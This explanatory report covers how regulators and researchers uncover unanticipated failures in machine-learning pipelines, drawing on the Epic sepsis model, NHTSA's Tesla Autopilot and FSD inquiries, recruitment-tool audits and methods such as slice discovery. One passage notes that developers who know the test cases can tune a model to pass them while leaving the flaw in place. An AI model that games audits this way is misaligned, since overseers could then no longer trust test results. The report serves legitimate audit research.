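# How regulators can find unknown failures in machine-learning systems by auditing the whole pipeline

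## What is a regulator's audit of a machine-learning pipeline, and what counts as an unknown failure?

Machine learning is a way of making software by deriving its rules from examples. A training procedure adjusts the numbers (weights) in a mathematical function, called a model, until its outputs fit the examples. Banks use models to judge credit applications, hospitals use them to spot patients who are getting worse, and chatbots run on very large ones. Since no programmer wrote the rules, an outsider can't tell from the code whether the rules are sound.

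A regulator is a public body with legal power to investigate and order changes. It can run test cases on the finished model, and it can also examine the pipeline, which is everything that produces and runs the model, from collecting the data to switching the model off. An audit is a formal examination of the system and its records against claims, rules or possible harms. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, sorts audits by depth. A governance audit checks policies and paperwork, an empirical audit uses inputs and outputs to measure what the system does, and a technical audit examines data, code and method.

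An auditor looks for failures, meaning behaviour that breaks a legal duty, contradicts a claim made about the system, or falls short of a reasonable expectation of safety. Many failures have names and standard tests. Others are unknown to everyone when the audit begins, and it is harder to say whether an outside examination can find them.

### The pipeline, stage by stage

*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a 2021 survey of research on governing machine learning by Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, divides a model's life into three phases, each with two stages: data preparation (collection and cleaning), development (training and testing) and deployment (serving and retirement).

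Suppose a hospital wants a machine-learning model to alert staff to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every fifteen minutes, the model will give each patient a risk score, and a high score will page a nurse. The hospital is invented, but several of its problems resemble those of the Epic Sepsis Model, which the American health-records company Epic Systems released in 2018 and hundreds of US hospitals adopted.

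*Collection.* The hospital gathers five years of electronic records. One ward kept paper charts until last spring, so its mostly elderly patients hardly appear in the records, and the alert will later score people like them inaccurately. Nothing in the data reveals this gap, so finding it depends on someone knowing about the ward's paper charts.

During cleaning, the team labels each past patient as septic or not, using billing codes because they are quick to extract. Patients who were treated for sepsis but billed for pneumonia are then labeled as not septic, and the error affects every later accuracy figure. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives non-clinical labels as one possible reason why the first version of Epic's model did worse in outside studies than in the company's own.

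*Training.* The training procedure gives antibiotic orders a heavy weight because patients on antibiotics often turn out to be septic. But a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the alert comes too late to warn them. The first version of Epic's sepsis model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Earlier research cited in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that, among admitted patients and at standard settings, that version caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

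*Testing.* The team tests the model on records it held back and counts each hospital stay once, but nurses see the scores one at a time. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the second version of Epic's model scored 0.86 per stay and 0.62 per prediction, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation of septic patients from the rest. It produced roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. Both scores are correct, so a hospital could accurately report only the 0.86 and still have an alert that its nurses may learn to ignore.

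*Serving.* A new disease can change the mix of patients a model is used on. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses said there were too many. The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may well have been right, because the patients who remained after elective surgery was cancelled were sicker.

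A hospital may retire a model and buy a better one while a satellite clinic keeps using the old one. Epic released the second version of its model in 2022, and it beat the first on every measure at all four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### The parties

Chandrasekaran and colleagues name six parties, which they call principals. The end user uses the system or is served by it, such as a hospital patient or a citizen who asks for benefits. The model owner, such as the hospital, has a task for the model to perform and decides who may use it. The model builder turns the owner's requirements into a working model, and the data collector supplies the data. An adversary is anyone who wants to disrupt any stage, for instance by corrupting the training records. The trusted arbitrator audits the others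 or settles disputes between them. The survey also calls this party the regulator and, for simplicity, treats the body that writes the rules and the body that enforces them as one.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. All four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study trained Epic's second version further on their own past patients before switching it on, so each was an owner and, to some extent, a builder. More often the roles are separate. The National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, from Britain's public-spending auditor, reports that in the public sector the developers are almost always different people from the owners, and that owners may fail to tell developers what they need. Failures can arise when one side lacks information that the other has. Our hospital may not know that its alert relies on antibiotic orders, and the software company may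 not know that nurses respond to every page.

EU law makes a slightly different distinction, between a provider, which develops a system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer, which uses the system in its own work. The software company would be the provider and the hospital would be the deployer.

### Attributing known failures and auditing for new ones

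The survey by Chandrasekaran and colleagues treats the discovery of failures as part of accountability, which it defines as each party's responsibility for what the system does. It uses the term attribution for identifying the responsible party. For failures that researchers already understand, attribution starts with detection, and the survey covers seven of these failures: unusual inputs, drift (real-world data coming to differ from the training data), poisoned data, inputs crafted to fool the model, theft of the model through repeated queries, attacks on privacy, and synthetic content such as deepfakes. Most of them can be detected in several ways. One way to detect drift, for example, is to check whether the error rate is rising. In 2021, Chandrasekaran and colleagues knew of no detector for privacy attacks on a running model.

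The survey treats failures that are "initially unknown" separately, under the title of auditing to identify new model failures. It uses the computer-security scholar Matt Bishop's definition of an audit as a formal examination that establishes a chain of events and actors, and extends it to include checking claimed properties of a model, such as freedom from bias.

Verifying a claimed property is an odd fit for finding unknown failures, because it tests for something that already has a name. The survey's worked examples are all of this kind: whether the owner really removed a person's data from the model, whether a privacy guarantee holds, and whether fairness was reported honestly. The survey leaves room for a search for new failures but doesn't quite describe how to carry it out. Its main practical suggestion is that owners keep detailed logs for auditors to use.

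### Unknown to whom?

Part of the difficulty lies in the word "unknown", which covers at least three situations.

A failure may be unknown to everyone. Suppose the hospital's laboratory installs a new analyser that reports results in a different order, and the alert misreads them without any sign of an error. No builder, nurse or inspector has thought of this, so there is no document to request and no test to run. The only option left is open-ended exploration. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, recommends red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the system), evaluation runs that look for new patterns of failure instead of confirming old ones, and tracking each new version for unexpected changes. Reports from people affected by the system also help. The Michigan nurses complained about too many alerts well before researchers had counted them across 24 hospitals.

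In other cases, the owner knows about a failure and the regulator does not. For example, a company might file away an internal test report showing that the alert misses patients on dialysis, and never mention it. To find this, a regulator needs the power to demand documents, time to read them, and interviews with the staff who ran the test, rather than ingenious test cases. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum observes that organisations usually know more about their systems than their regulators do, and that the complexity of algorithms can make this imbalance much worse. It also notes an imbalance between those who develop a system and those who buy it. The software company may know about a failure that the hospital does not, in which case a regulator that questions only the hospital will not learn of it.

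In the remaining case, the type of failure is known, but nobody has yet seen it in this system. After researchers criticised the first version of Epic's sepsis model for using antibiotic orders, anyone inspecting another sepsis model could check its list of inputs for the same problem. The auditor is then working from a catalogue of past failures, and the quality of the search depends on how complete the catalogue is and on whether the auditor recognises an old failure in a new setting.

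Risk analysts make similar distinctions. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) separates surprises that nobody could name, surprises that others knew about, and events that people had considered but judged too improbable to matter, and holds that they require different measures. The last group is a useful addition because an auditor can read which risks the owner dismissed, and why, and reopen the question. For example, a hospital's risk assessment might mention an epidemic and dismiss it in a line.

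Failures also move between these groups. Once one hospital reports the analyser problem, it is no longer unknown to everyone and becomes a catalogue entry for the other hospitals.

### What the auditor can see, and who the auditor is

The usual vocabulary for access comes from software testing, and Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set it out for AI:

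- With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs and see outputs, and nothing else.
- With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output.
- With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model's weights and internal activity, and run or modify the model.
- Outside-the-box access opens what surrounds the model, including training data, code, documentation and internal test results; access to staff belongs here too.

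White-box access does not give an auditor everything. An inspector with the sepsis model's weights would see how heavily it relies on antibiotic orders, but would learn of the billing codes only from the records of how the team prepared the data. The meaning of the term also varies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code and the training procedure as white-box access, though typically not the training data. An auditor who is promised "full access" therefore has reason to ask whether it includes the data.

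Chandrasekaran and colleagues tie access to whether an audit is internal, meaning the owner and auditor are the same entity, or external, meaning the two are independent. An internal audit resembles white-box assessment, with logs to draw on, while an external auditor who cannot trust the owner may have only queries to rely on. Relying on queries makes some sense because a dishonest owner could hand over false records, but such an owner can also tamper with the answers to queries. Casper and colleagues point out that developers who know the test cases can adjust the model's behaviour on those cases alone and leave the flaw in place.

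The survey does not follow its own definitions either. A few lines after giving them, it describes regulators as the ones who carry out internal audits, with a full view of the model's workings, code and logs. But a regulator is not the model owner, so under those definitions it cannot carry out an internal audit. The passage conflates who the auditor answers to with what the auditor can see.

Later work mostly separates the question of who carries out an audit from how much access they have. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) counts regulators among external auditors, alongside journalists, lawyers and civil society, and treats internal teams' better access as a fact about current practice. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes external audits that cover datasets, documentation and system logs. In *Towards Auditing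 AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), regulators typically have grey-box or white-box access, while outside researchers and ordinary users have only black-box access. For the most capable AI systems, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as one carried out by a third party with deep access to non-public information.

Conversely, a hospital that checks an alert it bought is an internal auditor by the survey's definition, but it may see only the scores if the software company keeps the model secret. Independence and access have to be secured separately, and a regulator with the right legal powers can have both.

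### Checking a list and looking beyond it

An auditor with access to every file can still spend the whole visit checking items on a predefined list, and several standard definitions seem to describe auditing this way. Verma and colleagues define an audit as an evaluation of compliance with predefined standards, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* also centres on compliance with regulation or norms. Read strictly, these definitions would exclude the search for unlisted failures from auditing.

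*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) says the basic weakness of current audits is that they test only for failures somebody anticipated, and it calls for investigations without preset criteria. According to *AI Assurance*, unanticipated failures exist because a model's behaviour depends on inputs that no one foresaw at design time, so engineers cannot list every way it might go wrong.

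Auditing against a list has advantages, however. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum found that an audit without agreed standards can provide advice but no assurance. With a list, the company knows what the regulator expects, two auditors have a fair chance of reaching the same verdict, and the regulator can cite the rule that the system broke when it orders a change. Some of the 35 audit practitioners whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed wanted more standardisation, and complained mainly that existing checklists were too vague or covered little besides fairness. Of the 390 audit tools that the researchers catalogued, 184 help auditors set and manage standards, and 43 help them discover harms. The tools came mostly from Western, English-language sources, and the count does not measure how well they work, but it suggests that more effort has gone into standards than into discovering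 harms.

The sepsis study by Wong and colleagues contains both kinds of examination. Its fairness audit checked a conventional list (age, sex, race and ethnicity) and found no major differences beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. Comparing whole hospitals revealed a problem that the list didn't cover. The second version gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count has come back, and at the University of Michigan 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria before that happened. Epic knew of the limitation and had advised discarding those early scores. The share of patients affected depended on how quickly each hospital ran its blood tests, and was between 10% and 20% at the other three hospitals.

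The two kinds of audit also support different conclusions when they find no failures. An auditor who checks a system against a list can state exactly what it passed, but one who searches and finds nothing can report only how long the search lasted, with what access and by what methods. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum notes that certainty would require trying every possible input. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could be reduced to a "checkbox exercise". They keep claims and standards as the basis of an audit but want auditors to choose their own criteria and to widen the scope when something unexpected comes up.

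## Have regulators found failures that the owners missed or did not report?

Unlike a company checking its own product, a regulator receives complaints and accident reports about many companies, so it can notice when one product keeps having a kind of accident that its rivals mostly avoid. It also has no sales to lose if the results are bad. But it usually starts investigating after something has gone wrong, knows the system less well than the engineers who built it, and gets much of its evidence from the company under investigation.

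Car safety in the United States offers good examples of both missed and unreported failures, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes many of its findings and its letters to companies. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving driver-assistance technology, generally within one or five days of receiving notice of the crash (Claims Journal, 2025). Drivers can also complain to NHTSA themselves.

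### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot keeps a Tesla in its lane and adjusts its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. NHTSA began investigating it in 2021 after Teslas crashed at scenes where emergency crews were working. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the investigators demanded field data and engineering details from Tesla and other carmakers, studied onboard video and data logs, held technical meetings with Tesla and tested cars themselves. For the 510 most recent crashes, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some.

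Regulators reviewed 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had allegedly been in use. They set aside 377 because the evidence was unclear, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was not fully on or was unrelated to the crash. The largest remaining group was 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path. Those crashes killed 14 people and injured 49.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, the investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. That time was at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 in which it was at least ten seconds. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with usable records of the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

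Autopilot checked whether drivers were paying attention, and these drivers had passed the check. A test of whether the check worked as Tesla intended might therefore have found nothing wrong. The evidence that Tesla's criteria were too weak came from comparing many crashes.

In the same review, NHTSA also found a less obvious problem. In 55 of the 446 crashes it studied most closely, the driver seems to have accidentally switched off the automatic steering by turning the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on. Forty-three of these crashes happened less than five seconds later.

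NHTSA could also demand the same information from Tesla's competitors, which Tesla could not do. In the rival cars NHTSA tested, lane-keeping paused when the driver nudged the wheel and then resumed on its own. Autopilot resisted the nudge and then switched its steering off, which can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an outlier because it combined weak checks on the driver with a system that drivers could use very freely.

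NHTSA found crashes involving Autopilot that Tesla's automatic reporting had missed, so the company did not know of every crash. Tesla gets automatic crash data mainly when an airbag or a similar explosive safety device goes off, and only if the car has a signal and a working antenna. Airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that US police report.

But it held video and logs for many of them, and the general danger was already known. NHTSA had investigated Autopilot after a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, and closed the inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect. Later in 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, recommended that carmakers find better ways to sense whether drivers are paying attention.

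In December 2023, more than seven years after the Florida crash, Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot and accepted that the system's controls might be insufficient in some circumstances. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. That month NHTSA also opened an inquiry into whether the recall was adequate. The inquiry covered about two million vehicles and listed 20 crashes.

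### Poor visibility and late reports

Tesla also sells Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable system that can handle city streets but still needs a driver to supervise it. FSD relies on cameras alone. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and added software to detect when the cameras' view was impaired. In October 2024, after four crash reports, NHTSA started to investigate whether this software worked in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust.

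The reporting order worked in this case, bringing the first four crashes to NHTSA's attention. NHTSA then learned of more from Tesla's answers to its questions. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes as of March 2026, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD either had not detected that its view was impaired or had not warned the driver until immediately before impact. NHTSA upgraded the case to a fuller engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles.

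The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it seven months later, on 27 June 2024. Tesla began developing an update to the detection software the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The timing suggests that having to report the crash prompted the repair, but it doesn't establish when Tesla first learned of the crash or what its engineers had already discussed.

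Other crash reports were also late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's reporting. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) refers to "numerous" reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crashes. According to Claims Journal, Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection and told NHTSA that it had fixed the fault.

In the visibility case, Tesla also described limitations in its internal data and labels that had kept it from consistently identifying the relevant crashes. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. A regulator that depends on companies' reports will tend to miss failures that the companies' own records do not capture.

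One question in the visibility inquiry is how much Tesla already knew about the limits of cameras. Among the papers Tesla gave NHTSA was an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July 2026 letter, calls the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of what a camera-only system cannot do. In the letter, NHTSA demands the emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments connected with the document. The title proves very little, and the document might be a routine test summary or an argument by an engineer who was overruled. But NHTSA could not have found it by test driving the cars.

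Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the questions, including the one about this document. The new deadline was almost three years after the fatal crash.

### What drivers noticed

Drivers' complaints can reveal failures that have not yet caused a crash, which crash reports cannot do. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into FSD breaking traffic laws, mainly by running red lights and moving into oncoming lanes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, of which 44 came from drivers' complaints and 14 from companies' crash reports or the media.

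Only three of the 44 complaints involved a crash, compared with 11 of the other 14 incidents. Most of the drivers who complained reported that the car had done something illegal but had not crashed. In total, the 58 incidents included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, with no deaths. Many are still allegations, and drivers may blame the car for their own mistakes, such as running a red light.

Several of the incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which makes the complaints more credible. NHTSA's work with the state police and transport authority indicated that the problem might be repeatable, and Tesla has since taken action to address it at that intersection. Reports that share a location are especially useful to a regulator because an investigator can go there and test the car. Other intersections may have the same problem without anyone having reported it.

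In January 2026, Tesla seems to have been unable to say fully whether it knew about these violations. NHTSA had asked it for relevant incidents, and Tesla searched its records for words that people might use to describe a traffic violation. The search returned many unrelated items. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) reports Tesla's explanation that 8,313 records still needed checking by hand, at about 300 a day. For the more detailed questions that followed, Tesla expected to process only ten incidents a week. It was also answering two other large NHTSA requests, and complained that the combined workload was hurting the quality of its responses.

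A company can have records of a failure without anyone there having recognised it as a pattern. Neither "known to the owner" nor "unknown" describes such a failure accurately. The regulator's demand made Tesla review its own records to answer a specific question.

Members of the public can also prompt an inquiry more formally, by petition. In September 2026 someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla's driverless taxis, alleging that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and attached links to three videos. NHTSA opened a review of the petition the next month (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The review covers about 1,000 vehicles and no crashes, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

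NHTSA also investigated Summon, a feature that moves a Tesla through a car park with nobody at the wheel, and closed the investigation without a recall. According to Electrek, the agency found that a fraction of 1% of millions of Summon sessions had led to an incident, typically a bump against a gate, a bollard or a parked car. In at least two crashes, snow had blocked the cameras and the system had failed to detect this. Tesla released six software updates during the investigation. The incidents were rare and did little harm, but the snow crashes resemble the visibility problem in FSD, and a regulator with the files on both can compare them.

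### Audits that did not wait for an accident

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, audited consenting companies that make AI recruitment tools. These tools suggest candidates, summarise CVs or score applicants. The ICO's announcement cites their growing use and their potential to exclude people unfairly as background, and mentions no particular accident or scandal (ICO, 2024). According to Hunton's *UK ICO publishes report on audit of AI recruitment tools*, the audits ran from August 2023 to May 2024 and produced 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes.

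Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics (traits such as sex or race that equality law covers). Others guessed a candidate's gender and ethnicity from their name. Some collected far more personal information than they needed and kept it indefinitely, building large databases of potential candidates without their knowledge.

The companies almost certainly knew about these practices, since several were product features. The ICO's *AI in recruitment outcomes report* describes tools that predict gender, ethnicity or age to find people who might make a workforce more diverse. A company selling such a tool knows that it guesses these traits, but may not know how often it guesses wrong. Cloisters' *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO’s recent audit outcomes report* describes a provider that had never formally tested its tool's accuracy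 and was content for it to do better than chance. The auditors found that the test was missing, but probably nobody knew what errors it would have revealed.

The companies accepted all 296 recommendations in full or in part, and the ICO later confirmed that they had carried out the agreed actions. That is a better record than most investigations have. The number of recommendations is a poor measure of harm, though, because one about an unclear privacy notice counts the same as one about a discriminatory filter. The audits were also voluntary, so a company with something to hide could have declined.

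The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks how the Dutch government spends money, also chose what to audit. In 2022 it published an audit of nine algorithms used by government bodies. Six failed at least one of its basic requirements. The police, for example, were not checking their crime-prediction system for bias. The Court of Audit can report to parliament but cannot order changes, so it isn't a regulator in the full sense. Its findings were also mostly about weak controls. The audit could establish that the police did not know whether their system was biased, but not whether it actually was.

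### A scandal that parents reported first

During the 2010s, the Dutch tax administration, which also pays childcare benefits, wrongly treated thousands of families as fraudsters and demanded that they repay large sums. One of its tools was a model that scored applications for risk, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

The families complained for years. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of them in 2017, and journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws pursued the story from 2018. The Dutch data protection authority, which had access to the administration's records, published its findings in July 2020. It concluded that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that in May 2018 the administration still held the dual nationality of 1.4 million people, which it no longer had any reason to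 keep.

The administration had chosen nationality as an input, so it already knew the model used it. It removed nationality in October 2018, well before the authority reported. The authority provided proof that parents could not. Parents could describe how the administration treated them, but they could not see the list of inputs, and a suspicion of discrimination is easy to deny without that list. The government resigned over the wider scandal in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry.

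### Rankings and recommendations

Online services are difficult for users to judge because each person sees only their own results. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum gives the example of Trivago, a hotel-comparison site. Australia's competition regulator inspected its algorithms and found that they favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates. Trivago obviously knew how it ranked hotels, but its customers had little chance of working it out.

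TikTok is a harder case because the alleged harm comes from a system working as designed. The European Commission opened proceedings in February 2024 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Two years later it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive, citing endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and its highly personalised video recommendation system. The Commission had examined TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and answers to its questions, along with outside research. In its view, TikTok had disregarded warning signs such as how much time children spent on the app at night. TikTok rejected the findings, which are preliminary and do not establish a breach.

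Journalists had studied the same recommender well before this, with far less access. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* set up 100 automated accounts to watch videos and recorded what TikTok learned about them and recommended next. Such an experiment can show what the recommender does to an account with given interests, but the Commission needed the company's records to find out how long real children stay awake watching and whether anyone at TikTok had looked at the figures.

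### Two failures that researchers found

Researchers without legal powers have also found serious failures. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the score underestimated Black patients' needs.

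The researchers had records from one large hospital for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, including the scores and separate measures of health. At the score where the hospital automatically considered patients for the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

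The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a conventional check of its accuracy by race would not have revealed the problem. The failure came from choosing to predict costs. No one has shown that the company that made the score had realised this, so it is one of the few cases here that was plausibly unknown to everyone. The records ran from 2013 to 2015, so the bias had gone unnoticed for at least four years.

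The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers on a version that reduced the bias by 84%. New York's financial and health regulators wrote to the company's owner, UnitedHealth Group, in the month the study appeared, in response to the researchers' findings.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the first version of the Epic sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found that it had a low detection rate. It scored 0.63 for separating septic patients from the rest, while Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documents. The researchers worked at a hospital that was using the model, so they didn't need access to its internal workings to compare its scores with what happened to patients.

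Epic objected that the study had ignored the tuning that hospitals should do before they switch the model on, but the following year it released a second version designed to be trained on each hospital's own patients. Researchers who publish a failure cannot make anyone stop using the product, and many organisations kept the old version for years.

### Who finds a failure first

| Failure | Who raised it first | Did the owner already know? | How long it took |
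|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot's weak checks on drivers | Accident investigators | In part | Over seven years from a fatal crash to the recall |
| FSD in poor visibility | Tesla, in compulsory crash reports | Still in dispute | 11 months from the fatal crash to an inquiry |
| FSD breaking traffic laws | Mostly drivers | Had records it had not sorted | Unclear |
| Unfair recruitment filters | ICO | Yes | Unclear |
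| Nationality in Dutch benefit checks | Parents, then journalists | Yes | Several years |
| No bias check on Dutch police system | Court of Audit | Unclear | No harm established |
| TikTok's allegedly addictive design | Researchers and journalists | Had the usage data | Several years |
| Cost used as a proxy for health needs | Researchers | Apparently not | At least four years |
| Epic model missing sepsis cases | Researchers | Unclear | About three years from release |

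In these cases, the first warning usually came from people who used the system, were subject to it, or had data about its effects. Public auditors found failures first only when they inspected systems without waiting for a complaint. Regulators more often followed someone else's warning, and they added the ability to connect scattered incidents, compare competitors and obtain records that nobody else could see.

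The cases in this table are a small and unrepresentative sample. They exclude the many failures that companies find and fix without telling anyone, as well as those that nobody has found. A large share of the cases involve one carmaker, partly because the American reporting order produces so many records.

Outsiders would probably find more failures if they had more access. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum heard that academics and non-profit groups often lack access to the systems they want to audit, and that they risk legal action if they collect the data by automated means. Official crash data is also only partly public. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported on three fatal crashes disclosed in NHTSA filings and noted that redactions limit what the public can learn from the filings.

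In June 2026 a Reuters investigation found weaknesses in the statistics that Tesla uses to promote FSD as safer than human drivers. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) wrote to NHTSA that the findings exposed dangerous gaps in the agency's own collection of safety data.

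## How can an auditor search for a failure that nobody has described?

The simplest way to look for unlisted failures is to check random cases by hand, but this works badly when failures are rare. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) considers a company whose model screens web pages for hate speech so that advertisers can avoid it. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If the model judges 95% of pages correctly, an inspector has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that the model passed as harmless. The model will also have wrongly flagged about 1,000 harmless pages in that sample.

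Researchers have developed several ways to focus the search where failures are more likely. These methods require different things from the company, and each tends to miss certain failures.

### Hunting for confident mistakes

Many models attach a confidence score to each answer. High-confidence errors are more dangerous than low-confidence ones because nothing flags them for review. Testers often check low-confidence answers first because errors are common there, but the owner can already identify those answers by their scores and send them to a person for review.

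Attenberg and colleagues paid people online to find a model's confident mistakes, and needed several attempts to get the incentives right. At first, workers waited up to several hours to learn whether a page they had submitted counted as a mistake. Once the researchers added instant feedback from the model, workers looked for the easy errors, which were harmless pages flagged as hateful. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the model was wrong. The final version had a separate task for each type of error and paid more for mistakes the model had made more confidently, up to 50 cents each.

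For comparison, the researchers also had people check a sample of pages spread evenly across the model's range of confidence. These inspectors found errors in 9% of the hate-speech cases, while the paid searchers found errors in 27% of the pages they submitted. For a second model, which detected adult content, the figures were 16% and 25%. In a quarter of the errors the searchers found, the model had classified an offensive page as harmless with complete confidence.

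The comparison slightly overstates the searchers' success, because it leaves out pages that they looked at and chose not to submit. It also doesn't measure how often the model fails in normal use. To run such a search, an auditor needs to be able to query the model and see its confidence, and needs people who can recognise an error. Few adults can tell whether a patient has sepsis, for example, though most can recognise hate speech. Searchers will also miss any type of failure that doesn't occur to them.

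*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that chooses which cases to check, leaving people only to supply the right answers. The algorithm collects the cases on which the model is confident and groups them by similar features and similar confidence. It takes one case from each group, and an expert supplies the true answer. It then returns most often to the groups that have produced mistakes, while still trying groups it has barely sampled.

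In one experiment, a model trained on pictures of black dogs and of cats that were not black learned to classify by colour, so it confidently labelled white dogs as cats. The search algorithm directed many of its queries to groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and few to white cats, which the model mostly labelled correctly.

This method requires a stock of realistic cases and an expert's time, but no access to the model's code or training data. It assumes that mistakes cluster together and that the recorded features can describe the clusters. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that if the features can't do this, no algorithm will beat a blind search. For example, if a sepsis alert makes mistakes on results from a new laboratory analyser, the algorithm could find the problem if the records show which analyser produced each result, but would have difficulty if they don't.

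*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines the two approaches. Its method learns simple rules that approximate how the model makes its confident predictions, then challenges crowd workers with those rules.

### Finding groups that a model serves badly

A model with high overall accuracy can still fail a particular group of people. For example, some models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays learned to rely on the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment. They often make mistakes on patients without a drain, who may still be waiting for a diagnosis.

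If hospital records listed which X-rays showed a drain, an auditor could simply compare the error rates. Usually they don't, so the auditor has to discover the group as well as the errors. Researchers call this slice discovery, a slice being a set of cases that share some attribute. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, do it in three steps:

1. *Embed.* A separate model converts each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar numbers. It converts written phrases in the same way, which makes it possible to compare phrases with images.
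2. *Slice.* An algorithm looks for clusters of similar images on which the audited model's answers often differ from the correct ones.
3. *Describe.* The software finds phrases whose numbers are close to those of the cluster, and offers them as a description of what the images have in common.

The researchers tested Domino on photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, in 1,235 settings where they already knew of a group on which the model performed badly. Domino identified 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave the exact name of the group in 35% of settings. Because it missed almost two-thirds of the groups, an auditor who runs it and finds nothing has only weak evidence that the model has no such failure.

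Slice discovery also depends on having correct answers to compare with the model's. If a hospital labels its past patients from billing codes that miss some cases, the software will count some of the alert's correct warnings as errors. A search that treated costs as the correct answers would probably have missed the bias in the health-needs score that Obermeyer and colleagues examined. No search of the data can find a group that the data leaves out, such as the patients of a ward that kept its charts on paper.

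*ProbeLLM* (2026) automates a similar step from single errors to recurring types for language models. It probes a model adaptively and groups the failures into "failure modes". In the paper's experiments, this uncovered a wider range of weaknesses than fixed sets of test questions did.

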